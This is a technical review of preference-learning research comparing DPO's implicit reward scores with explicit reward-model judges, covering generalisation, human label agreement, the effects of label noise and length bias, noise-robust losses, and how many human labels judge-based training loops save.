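A policy trained with DPO implicitly scores answers, so researchers can test it as a judge. They train two copies of a language model on the same labels, one with DPO and the other as an explicit reward model with an output layer for scores. Then they check how often each correctly ranks the two answers in new pairs.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

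That margin was enough to affect a policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using labels from either the explicit or the implicit judge. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 10.1% after the first DPO stage. The additional rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one.

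Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the whole answer. If only the output layer learns, one training step on a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

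$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The judge's score for a new answer goes up if the answer's representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, whichever words it uses. An implicit score is a sum of token log-probabilities, so the exact words matter. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some position takes probability away from the other tokens there, including "Certainly". Raising the winner's score can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

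In a small test of this, Razin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both the explicit and the implicit judges ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded versions of those answers, the explicit judges still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got 2% right. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed the order of the reworded answers.

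The differences on ordinary data were smaller and didn't all favour the explicit model. These are average accuracies over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | From the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
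| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | From the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit scores were ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The rewording results are probably more relevant to the training loop, because the kind of prompt usually stays the same while the policy's way of answering changes. A policy that moves to a new domain might do better with the implicit scores.

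Singhal and colleagues tested how quickly each kind of judge adapts to new answers. They took pairs from an early stage of *D2PO* training and gave each judge 5 or 50 new gold labels. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of pairs from that stage that the judge then ranked correctly, and the second is the percentage for pairs from slightly later in training.

| Task | Judge | No new labels | 5 new labels | 50 new labels |
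|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | Explicit | 60 / 57 | 61 / 59.5 | 62 / 60 |
| Word Collector | Implicit | 56 / 56 | 56 / 56 | 56.5 / 56 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Explicit | 43 / 53 | 57 / 57 | 57 / 55 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Implicit | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 |
| Unique Nouns | Explicit | 48 / 48 | 56.5 / 56 | 56 / 56 |
| Unique Nouns | Implicit | 54 / 41 | 54 / 41 | 54 / 41 |

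Accuracy changed for the explicit judges but hardly at all for the implicit ones. The result is inconclusive, as Singhal and colleagues say. Each test set had 250 pairs, so sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points. On two tasks, 50 labels helped no more than five, and no judge exceeded 62% accuracy. In the full *D2PO* loop, a separate judge with implicit scores did about as well overall as an explicit reward model.

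### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

The hypothesis behind *D2PO* is that a model can learn to assess answers from fewer labels than it needs to learn to write them. Swamy and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A reward model scores only finished answers. A policy writes one token at a time, so it needs to know how promising every unfinished answer is. For the penalised problem that DPO solves, the value of a partial answer $y_{1:t}$ is

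$$q(x,y_{1:t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,\,y_{1:t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

an average over all the ways the reference model might finish it. If people simply prefer emails that propose a new deadline, the judge has to detect a deadline. The policy has to learn, from the first word on, which openings tend to lead to one.

They use a maze to make the same point. A judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy producing a route has to make the right turn at every cell. A few labelled routes won't cover every cell.

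This could make training a judge first the better route even when the judge and the policy are the same kind of network. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. Training a judge therefore tends to find a simple rule that fits the labels, and the second stage uses computation to find a good policy for that rule. DPO searches all policies, including many that no simple rule would favour. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes would be equivalent again if DPO could search only the policies that are best for simple judges. They know of no way to impose that limit except by training the judge first.

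On this view, the judge adds an assumption that preferences follow a fairly simple rule. Its labels contain no new facts about people, so the gain depends on that assumption being roughly true.

To test this, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. In the other, the labeller scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A perfect judge would have to store the reference for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it. Training with a judge gained about 1 percentage point on the two-word summaries and nothing on ROUGE-L.

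Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. A judge that can't infer the reference for a post will also label new summaries of it badly, however hard they are to write. The experiments show that a judge doesn't always help, but they don't distinguish between the three explanations.

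Razin and colleagues dispute one use of the argument, the inference that a policy trained with DPO is likely to judge poorly if writing is hard to learn, because it must do both. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The policy's implicit scores ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the policy never wrote a correct cycle.

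An implicit score measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training. To put correct answers ahead by a score margin $\delta$, the policy needs to raise their total probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 3,000. A correct answer that started at one in a trillion would rise to about three in a billion, so the policy would still almost never write it, even though its implicit scores rank correct answers first.

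So the difficulty of writing doesn't explain why implicit scores generalise worse, and their sensitivity to exact words is a better explanation. But the experiment fits the claim about policies fairly well, since direct training fitted the labels without teaching the policy anything useful about producing cycles. The pattern was milder in the Google DeepMind experiments, where policies trained on fixed data were good at ranking pairs but worse at writing, and on-policy training had the opposite effect. A judge wouldn't have helped with the cycles either, because it can only choose between answers that the policy writes and has no reason to prefer one wrong cycle to another.

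Evidence from outside preference learning also suggests that models often learn to judge before they learn to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught language models invented facts and tracked how well they could recognise and produce correct statements. Recognition consistently developed first, and was sometimes well above chance while production was near zero. The gap usually closed with enough exposure, although one 3.8-billion-parameter model kept it throughout training. Swamy and colleagues expect the judge's advantage to disappear in the same way with enough labels, but 93,000 comparisons weren't enough to remove it for summaries.

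Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* how many labels a judge could save. In their toy task, an answer has two tokens and $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect preferences. With $n$ labels, the judge's squared error can fall to roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't fall below roughly $d/n$ once $n$ is large. They cite a measurement that found about 4% to 8% of a reward model's features mattered. If 200 of 4,000 features mattered, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many labels to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

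Even that faster rate is optimistic, because it requires a search over small sets of features, which is too slow at realistic sizes. The error proved for a practical method is about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's when labels are plentiful. However, in the paper's experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 labels, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit scores when labels were scarce.

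### When direct training does better

The same theory also describes cases where training a judge can lead to a worse policy. Shi and colleagues prove that if the judge's network can't represent what people want but the policy's network can represent the best policy, DPO with unlimited labels reaches that policy, while training on the judge's labels may not. If only the policy's network is too limited, using a judge does at least as well as DPO. If both networks are too limited, either method can do better.

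They checked this with GPT-2, using a public reward model as the labeller. When they weakened the judge by training only its last block and output layer, DPO on the labeller's choices beat training on the judge. When they used a perfect judge and froze half the policy's layers, training on the judge did better. Direct training had gold labels for every fresh pair in these runs, so the first result is mainly a warning about weak judges. It doesn't show that a small fixed set of human labels would have been enough.

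Other researchers argue that DPO is at fault and that better direct methods could fix the problem. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO's way of writing the score in terms of the policy can keep the policy close to the reference in the wrong way. They propose a direct loss that avoids this and needs no separate judge. If they're right, some of the advantage judges show in experiments comes from a weakness of DPO.

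*Humanline* (2025) changes the training procedure instead, limiting how far each update can move the policy and regularly replacing the reference model with a more recent one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these changes let training on a fixed dataset match training on fresh answers, and one version ran over six times faster. They didn't work with every dataset, and results were worse when the starting model was very unlikely to write the dataset's answers. A reward model labeled both the fixed and the fresh answers, so the experiment shows that a policy can sometimes be trained as well without fresh answers, but it doesn't show that a judge is unnecessary.

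## How much error in the labels can the policy stand?

The judges in the previous section ranked about 60% of new pairs correctly on Word Collector and 75% on UltraFeedback, so a policy trained on their labels learns from many wrong ones. Whether that's too many depends on how good the human labels are and whether the judge's mistakes cancel out.

### How often people agree

How often two people give the same answer depends mainly on what they are asked. *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, asked people whether a piece of work met specific factual requirements, such as a computed value within a set tolerance. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, asked experienced professionals to compare finished work from their own occupations. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers judged how helpful answers about engineering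 or cooking were, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

| What people judged | Source | Two people agree | A model judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual requirements | *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Answers about cooking | *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* | 77.2% | 62–80% |
| Professional work | *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
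| Answers about engineering | *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* | 69.3% | 62–78% |
| Persuasiveness | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 72.0% (with the majority) |

The measured rate of agreement also depends on whether ties are included. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie was a possible answer, and 81% when the researchers left ties out.

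A single label is more likely to be right than these percentages suggest, because two people disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. They then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 71% means each label is right 82% of the time, and agreement of 56% means each is right 67% of the time.

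But many pairs have no right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second, not counting cases where everyone had only a slight preference. In samples of these disagreements, the most common cause was differing views on how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Unclear prompts accounted for about a fifth. Mistakes in the answers, which one annotator might miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. For pairs with no right answer, a label's "accuracy" can only mean whether it matches what most people would choose.

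Published datasets can look much more consistent than this. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and got 0.27 and 0.39. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 for 40,000 pairs, with little difference between general questions, science and code. They recruited specialists and checked their work, but they also kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. Their figure therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is a poor guide to how often two of their annotators would agree on a new pair.

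Labellers' time and tools also make a large difference. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to follow a detailed protocol and let them use search engines and language models to check facts and code. People without help from language models matched the resulting labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models on their own matched 75% and 63%. When the researchers showed the models similar pairs with their human labels, the models matched 93% and 84%, though the comparison may favour the models because the annotators had also used language models.

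The same team tested how much the protocol matters for training. Their starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Training it on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Labels from the same annotators under the full protocol, on a comparable set of pairs, raised it by 3.2 points. Human labels made in a hurry may be little more useful than a model's labels.

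### When a model judge seems to beat people

On persuasiveness, the model agreed with people's majority choice more often than people agreed with each other. Part of the gap arises because a majority is less noisy than one person, but that effect is small here. Two people who are each right 67% of the time would agree on 56% of pairs, and one such person would match the majority of three such people on 59%, far below the model's 72%. For a fairer comparison, *STATe-of-Thoughts* removed one annotator at a time and checked whether that person or the model agreed better with the rest. The model did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of comparisons.

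The same kind of check can give the opposite result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software benchmarks in which people rated code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a code change) and the readability of code. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. A person's agreement with the other raters was 0.84 on whether summaries of Java code covered the right content, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the raters was 0.58. Newer models hadn't closed the gap, as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.59.

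On the summaries that divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo seemed far ahead of people, at 0.45 against 0.02. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place, used the remaining raters' disagreement to pick the contested summaries, and found that the person had a similar lead. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look unreliable and anyone outside the group look good by comparison. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns of a related problem with averages. Its model judges agreed with the mean of two experts' ratings of emotional support at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the criterion.

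Models beat ordinary raters at some tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google DeepMind model that could search the web with crowdworkers who checked the same 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. High-quality raters had supplied the reference labels. The model was right 87.7% of the time, individual crowdworkers 75.1%, and a majority vote of crowdworkers 80.6%. If a developer used those crowdworkers' labels to correct the model, most of the corrections would be wrong. For questions of taste, people are still the standard because the aim is to give them what they prefer, but one person's label is a noisy measurement of those preferences.

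### What random errors cost

At the first DPO step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the size of a pair's step doesn't depend on the label. The label only sets the direction. Call the step that the correct label would cause $g$. A wrong label causes $-g$. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the average step is

$$(1-e)\,g + e\,(-g) = (1-2e)\,g.$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the policy still moves in the right direction, but half as far per label as it would with correct labels. If half are wrong, it makes no progress on average.

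Extra labels can make up for this, but it takes more of them than one might expect. Each step reflects the peculiarities of two particular answers as well as anything general about what makes an answer good. Over $n$ pairs, the general part adds up in proportion to $n(1-2e)$, while the peculiarities partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio between the two is proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,(1-2e)$, which is the same as for

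$$n_{\text{correct}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

labels without errors. This approximation works when any one pair carries little information about the general direction, as is usual with long texts.

One round of the UltraFeedback run in *D2PO* has 1,280 judge-made labels and 100 gold ones. At different levels of accuracy, the judge's labels are worth:

| Judge's accuracy | Equivalent number of correct labels |
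|---|---|
| 55% | 13 |
| 60% | 51 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 70% | 205 |
| 75% | 320 |
| 80% | 461 |
| 90% | 819 |

If the 100 gold labels are all correct, the judge's labels are as useful as the gold labels when the judge is about 64% accurate. If the gold labels come from people who are right only 75% of the time, they are worth 25 correct labels, and the judge needs only about 57% accuracy to match them. This illustration assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and it ignores that gold labels are also used to train the judge.

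Each round of Word Collector has 32 labels from the judge and 2 gold labels. If the judge is right 60% to 62% of the time, its 32 labels together are equivalent to 1.3 to 1.8 correct ones, slightly less than the two gold labels. Adding them still nearly doubles what the policy can learn in a round, at almost no labelling cost.

Noise in human labels also makes a judge look worse than it is. If the labels on the test pairs are right 75% of the time, even a perfect judge scores 75%. A judge that is right 57% of the time agrees with these labels on only 53.5% of pairs, which is easy to mistake for guessing.

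Assuming that errors are equally likely on every pair probably overstates the harm they do, because judges tend to make more mistakes on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer matters little. Since the errors are uneven, a policy could also gain by giving more weight to the labels the judge is more confident in. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, so 75% overall. If every label counts equally, as in *D2PO*, $n$ labels are worth $0.25n$ correct ones. If each label counts in proportion to its own $1-2e$, they are worth $0.41n$, about 64% more. The update from Asghari and colleagues weights labels almost exactly this way, because its factor of $p-\tfrac12$ is half of $1-2e$ when the judge's probabilities are accurate. The gain disappears if the judge is often confident and wrong.

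### Experiments with flipped labels

The formula predicts that a large dataset can tolerate a lot of random error before performance collapses. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested this on two tasks with three kinds of artificial noise. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, keeping the win rate above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

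This fits the arithmetic fairly well. With 45% of labels wrong, each label is worth a hundredth of a correct one, so 90,000 labels are still worth 900 correct ones. A loop that collects a few thousand judge-made labels can tolerate much less label error. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) flipped labels in a public dataset of dialogues from Anthropic and measured how often the policy's implicit scores ranked test pairs correctly. DPO ranked 63.63% of the pairs correctly with the original labels and 55.23% with 40% of them flipped. The original labels also contain errors, as the paper notes, and these compound with the artificial ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 40% of all labels at random leaves 45% wrong.

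### Losses that allow for errors

Several researchers have changed the DPO loss to allow for wrong labels. Let $\ell_+$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given and $\ell_-$ the loss for the opposite label. A method called cDPO assumes a known error rate $\varepsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\ell_-.$$

This keeps the policy from favouring any labelled winner too strongly. The loss is lowest when the policy's implicit scores give the labelled winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 1. cDPO didn't help much with flipped labels in the experiment above, where its accuracy fell from 63.48% to 55.31%, almost the same as DPO's.

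Another method, rDPO, subtracts the opposite loss and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the share of wrong labels really is $\varepsilon$, rDPO's loss equals, on average, the loss that correct labels would have given. But the correction can't recover lost information. At the first step, the gradients for a label and its reverse are exactly opposite, so rDPO just multiplies DPO's gradient by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. This restores the average gradient to its full size but increases the noise by the same factor, so the $n$ labels still carry only as much information as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correct ones.

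*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* proposes Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose label strongly contradicts the policy. Under noise, it reached a win rate of 61.65% while DPO and cDPO got worse. The method assumes that the policy is more often right than the label when the two conflict. That seems reasonable for random flips in a fixed dataset, but it is riskier when the labels come from a separate judge, because the labels that contradict the policy are the ones that can correct it. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares newer methods with all three of these losses, again by flipping 20% or 40% of labels at random. Much of this literature therefore tests random error, which does the least damage.

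### Errors that point the same way

A judge's errors often push the policy in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random errors do. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a public reward model called FsfairX on pairs with known winners. The model was right on 95% of pairs when the better answer was longer and on 78% when the better answer was shorter.

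Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, so the better answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. Correct labels would then favour the longer answer 50% of the time, but this judge favours it 58.5% of the time, which gives a net push of 0.17 steps per label towards length. The push adds up to 17 steps after 100 labels, with random variation of about 10, and to 218 steps after 1,280 labels, with variation of about 36. More labels only make the policy learn the bias more reliably, even though the judge is right on 86.5% of pairs overall, an excellent rate by the standards of the table above.

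Shinoda and colleagues used the judge FsfairX to label answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then trained the model on those labels with DPO. This made its answers about 20% longer. Training on labels from two other judges, which were about equally accurate whether the better answer was longer or shorter, made its answers 11% to 12% longer. So some of the extra length may reflect real preferences, and some probably comes from FsfairX's bias.

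A bias is fairly easy to reduce, but only once someone has identified it. When the researchers subtracted a small penalty per character from FsfairX's scores to counter its length bias, the trained model's answers became slightly shorter than before training. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 44.0%, although its unadjusted win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%.

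Even a small number of errors can do serious damage if they all concern the same thing. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models on about 186,000 satisfaction labels extracted from real conversations between users and chatbots. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, 0.3% of the total. A judge with 4 billion parameters preferred the proper refusal on 90.4% of test pairs with this correction, but on only 28.5% without it. The correction changed accuracy on ordinary chat, mathematics and code by a point or less. The formula suggests that the same number of random errors would have reduced the labels' value by about 1%.

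People made those errors, and people often make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers were each right about 75% of the time, and the majority vote, with about five ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Presumably some sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

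Majority votes among models have the same problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons between research plans. A majority vote of three model judges, including GPT-5-Thinking, matched the experts on 69.2%, though with only 100 samples the difference could be chance. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a pool of eight untrained judges predicted people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers less accurately than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Adding judges that share a mistake doesn't remove it. The human labels helped because they added information that none of the eight judges had.

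### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If a judge's mistakes cluster on certain pairs, a developer can save human effort by sending only those pairs to people. To find likely mistakes, Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checking model's confidence by running it up to 50 times per sentence and recording how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where the most common verdict came up in at most 62% of runs, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy from the model's 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small because people handled only 15% of the sentences.

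Giving the crowdworkers search results and quotations that the model had found raised the overall figure to 91.3%. But showing them the model's verdict and confidence led them to rely on the model too much. For the same reason, a gold label is not an independent check on the judge if the labeler has already seen the judge's choice.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for wrong labels instead of uncertain ones. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model mostly learns patterns that hold across many pairs, so a label that contradicts its scores is suspect. The method sorts the pairs by how well the labels match the scores. It automatically flips the labels that contradict the scores most strongly, and people label the next most suspicious group. The reward model then retrains on the human labels, each repeated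 several times, and on the model-made labels that best match its scores. This cycle runs up to five times.

When people labelled 6% of a dialogue dataset, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling 7% of a dataset of Reddit post summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of random pairs gave only marginal gains. The final accuracies are surprisingly high, given that the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on only 73% of summary pairs. The test labels may have been unusually consistent, and accuracy might be lower on ordinary ones.

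Xu and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on the different sets of labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader. These are the win rates against the model before DPO:

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with suspicious pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

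The mixed labels beat the fully human ones by about 2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method leaving out noisy labels when it trains the reward model. A model did the grading, so the small lead deserves some caution.

In a separate test, the human labels made almost no difference unless the method repeated them and left out doubtful model-made labels. Otherwise, the many wrong labels from GPT-4o outweighed them. *D2PO* avoids this problem in its judge by training it only on gold labels.

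A judge's confidence is a poor guide to some kinds of disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted about as clear a winner when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models had trained on every annotator's label. Disagreement among several judges gives some warning that their choice may not match people's. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three model judges compared pairs of grammar corrections, and four annotators then checked 100 of the pairs. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the judges' choice matched it 77.4% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split.

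But the unanimous judges were still wrong on more than a fifth of those pairs, and a rule that sends only split decisions to people would never find these mistakes. A judge that confidently favours long answers would go undetected in the same way. This is another reason to pick at least some of the gold-labelled pairs at random.

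## How many human labels does the design save, and at what cost?

A judge that is often wrong can still save human labels if it produces enough labels itself. To measure the saving, *D2PO* gave every method the same number of gold labels, including the 1,600 from before the loop, and compared the policies' scores. Scores on the four synthetic tasks are averages over three runs.

The most informative comparison is with the gold-only loop, which also collects labels on the policy's recent answers but has no judge. If *D2PO* does better, the judge's extra labels are probably the reason.

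| Task | Gold labels during the loop | *D2PO* compared with the gold-only loop |
|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 4,000 | Higher score |
| Contrastive Distillation | 2,000 | Higher score |
| Unique Nouns | 1,000 | Reaches the top score with fewer labels |
| Math Expressions | 2,000 | No clear advantage |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 500 | Higher score |
| UltraFeedback, Eurus | 3,000 | Higher score |

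On the synthetic tasks, both loops did much better than ordinary DPO or a fixed judge with the same number of labels. A large part of the saving therefore comes from labelling fresh answers, which doesn't require a judge.

Singhal and colleagues conclude from the Math Expressions result that the gain may depend on the task. One possible reason is that a judge has to work out the sum to recognise a correct solution, so judging is hardly easier than solving.

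The main example of the saving in *D2PO* contains a mistake, probably the wrong task name. According to the paper, its method reaches a score of about 35 on Word Collector with 100 gold labels, and the gold-only loop needs 300. But the maximum score on Word Collector is 30, and the best gold-only run reached 16.2. A score of 35 fits Unique Nouns, where training with a fixed judge reached 33.2 and the paper's sample answers score up to 40.

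Even for Unique Nouns, claiming a threefold saving would be misleading, because that count leaves out the 1,600 starting labels. With those included, the design uses 1,700 labels instead of 1,900, a saving of about 11%. The threefold figure is fair only if the developer already has the starting labels, for example from a public dataset.

On UltraFeedback, the labeller that supplied the gold labels also scored the policies, so Singhal and colleagues ran AlpacaEval as an outside check. They found no consistent pattern. With GPT-4 as the labeller, *D2PO* had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.3%, against 6.4% for the loop without a judge. With Eurus as the labeller, *D2PO* had 6.3%, against 10.4% for the loop without a judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the first gap could easily be chance, but the second is about three times the sampling error and goes against *D2PO*. Singhal and colleagues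 suggest that their labellers' preferences differ from the benchmark's. If so, the higher scores in the table show a closer fit to the labeller but don't establish that the chat answers are better.

### Reusing the gold labels

The judge's labels might help simply because they allow more training steps, which a developer could get for free by training on each gold label several times. Singhal and colleagues tested this on Word Collector with different numbers of passes:

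| Passes over each batch of gold labels | Training pairs, counting repeats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

Four passes worked best, and the main comparison uses four. With 16 passes, the policy trained on as many pairs as in *D2PO*, but the score fell to 2.1. The small $\beta$ is a likely cause, because it keeps DPO taking nearly full-sized steps on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Each further pass would then mostly reinforce the peculiarities of the same few answers.

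Mixing older gold-labelled pairs into each batch didn't help either. The best result was 14.5, with the last 128 pairs, and the result fell to 12.1 with the last 512.

Each of the judge's labels carries little information, since the judge is right only about 60% of the time on this task. But unlike a repeated human label, each comes with a new pair of answers, so the policy can take many more steps without overfitting to a few examples. This test covers one task and a 125-million-parameter policy. On UltraFeedback, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, two passes worked better than four, so larger models may gain even less from reusing labels.

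### Matching 200,000 choices with 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the March 2026 paper by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a much larger saving. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the judge starts from the same model. The 200,000 training prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
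2. Of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt, the one on which the judge's scoring networks disagree most goes to the simulated labeller.
3. The judge trains on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt, using the updated judge's predictions. One is the pair that the labeller compared, and the other consists of the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts, and nobody labels these. It trains on the best answer against the worst, and the second-best against the second-worst.

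Each gold label comes with four judged pairs, compared with 13 to 32 in *D2PO*. The policy learns only from the judge's predicted probability $p$, with a push on each answer proportional to $p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$.

The policy trains on every pair in both orders. Without the constant $\epsilon$, a prediction of 55% gives pushes of 0.05 on one answer and −0.05 on the other, which add up to zero. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, the pushes would be 0.06 and −0.04, a small net push towards the answers that the policy already writes.

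Without the constant, the win rate rises for a while and then falls sharply. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided this collapse, but both gave worse results. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of a losing answer shifts some probability to answers the judge hasn't seen, and the constant offsets this.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. The same simulated labeller supplied the training choices and calculated the win rates, so the result shows how quickly each method learned that labeller's preferences.

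Offline training here uses a fixed judge. All the labelled pairs come from the starting policy, the judge trains on them once, and then the policy trains on the judge's predictions. The tenfold saving is therefore the advantage of a well-run updated judge over a fixed one. Online training without a judge wasn't competitive, but it still improved somewhat on offline training.

### Online updating and the choice of pairs

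Asghari and colleagues also tested a plain online method. It runs the same cycle, but in step 2 the labeller gets a random pair from the 16 answers. The only other difference is in the judge's scoring layers, and the more complex layers didn't improve the other methods. The gap between plain online training and the full method is therefore mainly due to choosing pairs by uncertainty.

Both parts seem to matter. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the results in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, concludes that plain online training beats offline training but falls short of the full method. The paper gives the tenfold figure only for the full method, so it doesn't show precisely how much each part contributes.

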